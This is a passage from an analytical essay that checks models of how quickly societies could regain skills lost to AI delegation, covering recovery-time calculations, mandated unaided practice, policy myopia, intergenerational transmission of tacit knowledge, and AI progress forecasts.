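For a = 0.05, e = 0.01 and h = 0.5, people reach half of full skill in 92 units of time, far sooner than the 2,000 given by the estimate 1/(a·e). That estimate keeps learning at its starting pace, but in the equation each gain in skill speeds up further learning. At a skill of 0.1, people learn about ten times as fast as at zero. Even at the starting pace, they would reach half of full skill in 1,000 units.

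The table shows recovery times for a learning rate of 0.05.

| Residual skill, e | Time to half of full skill | Time to nine-tenths | 1/(a·e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 29 | 61 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 45 | 84 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 92 | 135 | 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 138 | 182 | 20,000 |
| 0.0001 | 184 | 228 | 200,000 |

When e is small, recovery time grows with the logarithm of 1/e. Each tenfold cut in residual skill therefore adds about 46 units to the recovery time, but multiplies 1/(a·e) by ten. In their sensitivity analysis, Park and colleagues report recovery times of 77.8 units when e is 0.01 and 28.0 when it is 0.25. The exact solution gives 77.7 and 27.9 for a population that starts with a skill of 0.01 and aims for 0.5, so their own results support the shorter estimate.

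Residual skill, e, still affects how quickly a population recovers. Raising e from 0.01 to 0.1 would halve the time needed to reach half of full skill, and Park and colleagues recommend using training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships to keep it above about 0.1. But losing most of the remaining skill would delay recovery, not make it practically impossible.

#### Where "centuries" comes from

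Ninety-two units is less than two years if the unit is a week, almost eight years if it is a month, and nearly a century if it is a year. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it. Recovery would take that long only if the learning rate were very low.

They did estimate a low rate from the mathematics scores of 15-year-olds in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Their best estimate of a is 0.013, with a range from 0.008 to 0.038. The next table shows how many years it would take to regain half of full skill if the learning rate is yearly.

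| Learning rate per year | Years if e is 0.1 | Years if e is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 (bottom of estimated range) | 282 | 572 |
| 0.013 (best estimate) | 174 | 352 |
| 0.038 (top of estimated range) | 59 | 121 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 9 |

The estimated learning rates give recovery times of centuries, but they are hard to believe as measures of how fast people can learn. On the model's scale, the average 15-year-old in rich countries had a skill of about 0.64 in 2003. Most had started school about ten years earlier knowing almost no mathematics. With e at 0.01, learning that much in ten years requires a learning rate of about 0.5, roughly 40 times the best estimate. Those children had teachers, which a country that had lost the skill might not. Even so, the low estimate describes how slowly national averages changed over two decades in countries where nobody was trying to rebuild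 mathematics from nothing.

The decade of loss doesn't fit the model either. The model's standard forgetting rate is 0.03 per unit of time. If the unit is a year, ten years of complete delegation would leave people with 74% of the skill they began with. If the unit is a month, experts would be left with about 3%, but could regain half of full skill in a little over five years. Neither choice gives a ten-year loss followed by centuries of recovery. Getting both would require combining a forgetting rate measured over weeks in one group of people with a learning rate estimated over decades in another.

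In the exact solution with e at 0.01, people would need to learn at a rate of at least 0.15 a year to regain half of full skill within 30 years, and about 0.92 a year to do so within a five-year term. On this model, a skill with almost no practitioners left would probably take longer than a five-year term to restore, but could be restored within a generation. Half of full skill might be too low a standard for a job such as inspecting bridges.

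### Requiring people to practise

Park and colleagues also tested a remedy, requiring people to do a fixed share of their work without AI. They simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with an AI whose capability was 0.9 on the same scale as human skill. People could increase or reduce their use of AI, and were influenced by how much others used it.

| Required share of work without AI | Typical skill at the end |
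|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

A 20% requirement, equal to one day without AI in a five-day week, left people with 92% more skill than no requirement did, but still less than a third of full skill. Park and colleagues say in their introduction that such a rule would preserve most human capability, but in these simulations only the 40% rule did. AI failures also raised average skill, which was 0.346 when AI was unavailable a quarter of the time and 0.127 when it never failed.

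The gains grow with the amount of practice, at least up to 30%, which may favour concentrating practice in fewer people. If half the profession did 40% of its work unaided and the other half did none unaided, the table's figures would average 0.344, more than the 0.305 from a 20% rule for everyone. This comparison is rough because people in the simulation influence each other, but it agrees with Lambiotte's result that skill matters most among those who still work without AI, and with the case for keeping a small reserve of practitioners.

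The model's exact numbers should not guide policy yet. In the simulation, skill collapses once AI capability passes about 0.85. Typical skill is 0.59 at that point and falls to 0.16 when AI capability reaches 0.90. On the exam and coding tests that Park and colleagues used, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023. They accept that current evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the sudden threshold or the two stable states. They call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact". Even the forgetting rates rest partly on studies with disputed results, including the Polish colonoscopy study.

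People who never use a skill tend to lose it, so there is a case for some unaided practice regardless of the threshold. The US Federal Aviation Administration already recommends that airline pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low.

### When a model assumes the decline

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies similar reasoning to governments after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. In this account, governments focus on visible crises, neglect prevention, and hand more and more decisions to AI. Eventually they lack the staff to challenge its recommendations. In the main simulation, they pass an "irreversibility threshold" after 15 to 20 years.

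That date depends on the assumption that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year through delegation and another 9% through disuse. Sahoo took these rates from research on outsourcing, privatisation and individual skills, not from measurements of governments that use AI. Lower rates move the threshold to 40 to 50 years, and higher rates move it to 8 to 12 years. The model also assumes irreversibility, because its equation for capacity contains only losses and a government therefore cannot rebuild what it has lost.

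Sahoo supports the argument with American budget figures that put spending on prevention in 2007 at $150 billion and also at about 86% of all federal spending. Federal spending that year was well over $2 trillion, so the figures cannot be right as described. The research on disaster spending suggests that governments may well neglect prevention, but this simulation adds little evidence about how long they would take to recover.

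### When novices learn from weaker experts

An economy can also lose expertise while employment stays the same. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how people pass on tacit knowledge, the practical judgement that nobody can fully write down. Each person is a novice in one period and an expert in the next. Novices do routine work for an expert and reach that expert's skill level. The best experts each train more than one novice, so their methods spread and the economy grows.

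Suppose AI takes over some of the novices' tasks. Each expert then needs fewer novices, so the best experts hire fewer, and the novices they no longer hire work for weaker experts instead. Output rises immediately because AI does the automated tasks better and more experts can find enough staff. But more novices now learn from weaker experts, and they later pass on what they learned.

If an expert used to train n novices and now trains n − d, output changes relative to an economy without the new automation by the factor

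(m/h)^d × (1 − d/n)^(θ(T+1) − 1)

Here m/h is the productivity of machines relative to novices at the automated tasks, θ measures how far the best experts stand out from the rest, and T is the number of periods since the change. In Ide's illustration, n falls from 1.7 to 1.2, machines are twice as productive as novices, and θ is 0.5. Output is at first 68% higher than it would have been without the change, then 41% higher after one period and 19% higher after two. After three periods it is slightly lower, and the gap widens from then on.

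The discount rate in the illustration implies periods of ten years, so the gains last for about 30 years. Six successive five-year governments could point to higher output than without the automation. Restricting the automation would be a policy investment that paid off only after a generation. Employers have little reason to fix the problem themselves. Novices would gain from training with the best experts but cannot borrow against their future earnings to pay for it, so those experts ignore part of the value of the training places they cut.

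In Ide's model, reversing the automation after ten years would restore the old growth rate, but output would remain permanently 16% below the path it would otherwise have followed. Whether this loss counts as irreversible depends on the output level agreed as the target for recovery. Experts in the model never become less skilled than earlier ones, so the economy soon returns to any past level of output, but it never reaches the level it would have had without the automation.

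The result depends on how AI changes experts' work. If AI saves experts enough time to run more projects, the best experts may take on more novices in total, which speeds up growth. Automating tasks that teach novices nothing also does no harm. Ide thinks the fall in junior hiring so far looks more like displacement, but accepts that the data do not show which experts young workers ended up with. Growth continues in the model only if the supply of better expertise is practically unlimited. The model also leaves out novices who learn from AI, though Ide says AI might spread tacit knowledge by giving novices many examples and guidance on demand.

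### Faster repair and faster AI progress

In these models, AI tutoring could change the speed of relearning. If it doubled that speed, the point of return in Lambiotte's main example would rise from 0.32 to 0.49, and every recovery time in Park's model would halve. AI could also preserve some residual skill after human teachers have gone. If it raised e from 0.01 to 0.1 as well as doubling the learning rate, the time to regain half of full skill would fall from 92 units to 23. If each unit is a year, the repair would take less than a generation instead of most of a century.

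No trial has shown gains this large for a whole profession, and the encouraging results described earlier come from students, not from professionals rebuilding a lost skill.

AI can already make some other repairs much faster. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described how Claude, an AI model supervised by one engineer, rewrote a software project of about 535,000 lines in a different programming language in 11 days. If people care only about what software does, rebuilding it may soon take days instead of months or years.

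This was easier than recovering a lost capability, because the original program still existed and the AI could follow it. The project also did not restore any programmer's lost skill, and someone still has to judge whether the rebuilt software is safe to use. German universities recovered much sooner from the bombing of their buildings than from the dismissal of their scientists, and AI may widen that gap by speeding up the repair of things more than the training of people.

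Rapid AI progress could disrupt any long repair plan. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On this forecast, the largest changes could come within the current American presidential term, with the next election in November 2028.

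If the forecast is right, b would rise above 1 for almost every task, and in Lambiotte's model even experts would adopt AI. Many skills would no longer be worth restoring for their output. A twelve-year training programme that began in 2027 would produce its first graduates in 2039, for jobs that might have changed several times by then. A government could reasonably hesitate to pay for such a programme, except to train people to oversee AI.

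But faster AI progress does not make experienced people retire sooner. In the profession with twelve years of training described earlier, the number of qualified people would not begin to fall until twelve years after it stopped taking trainees. If AI overtook experts in 2028, most of those experts would still be of working age in the early 2030s, and many could probably regain their skills within months. Mass dismissals would leave less time to reverse the loss, because people who moved into other work would be harder to bring back.

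Human skill may be in more danger if AI progress is slow than if it is fast. If AI remains good enough for 30 years that employers stop training people, but too unreliable to work alone, most of the people who could check its work will retire without successors.
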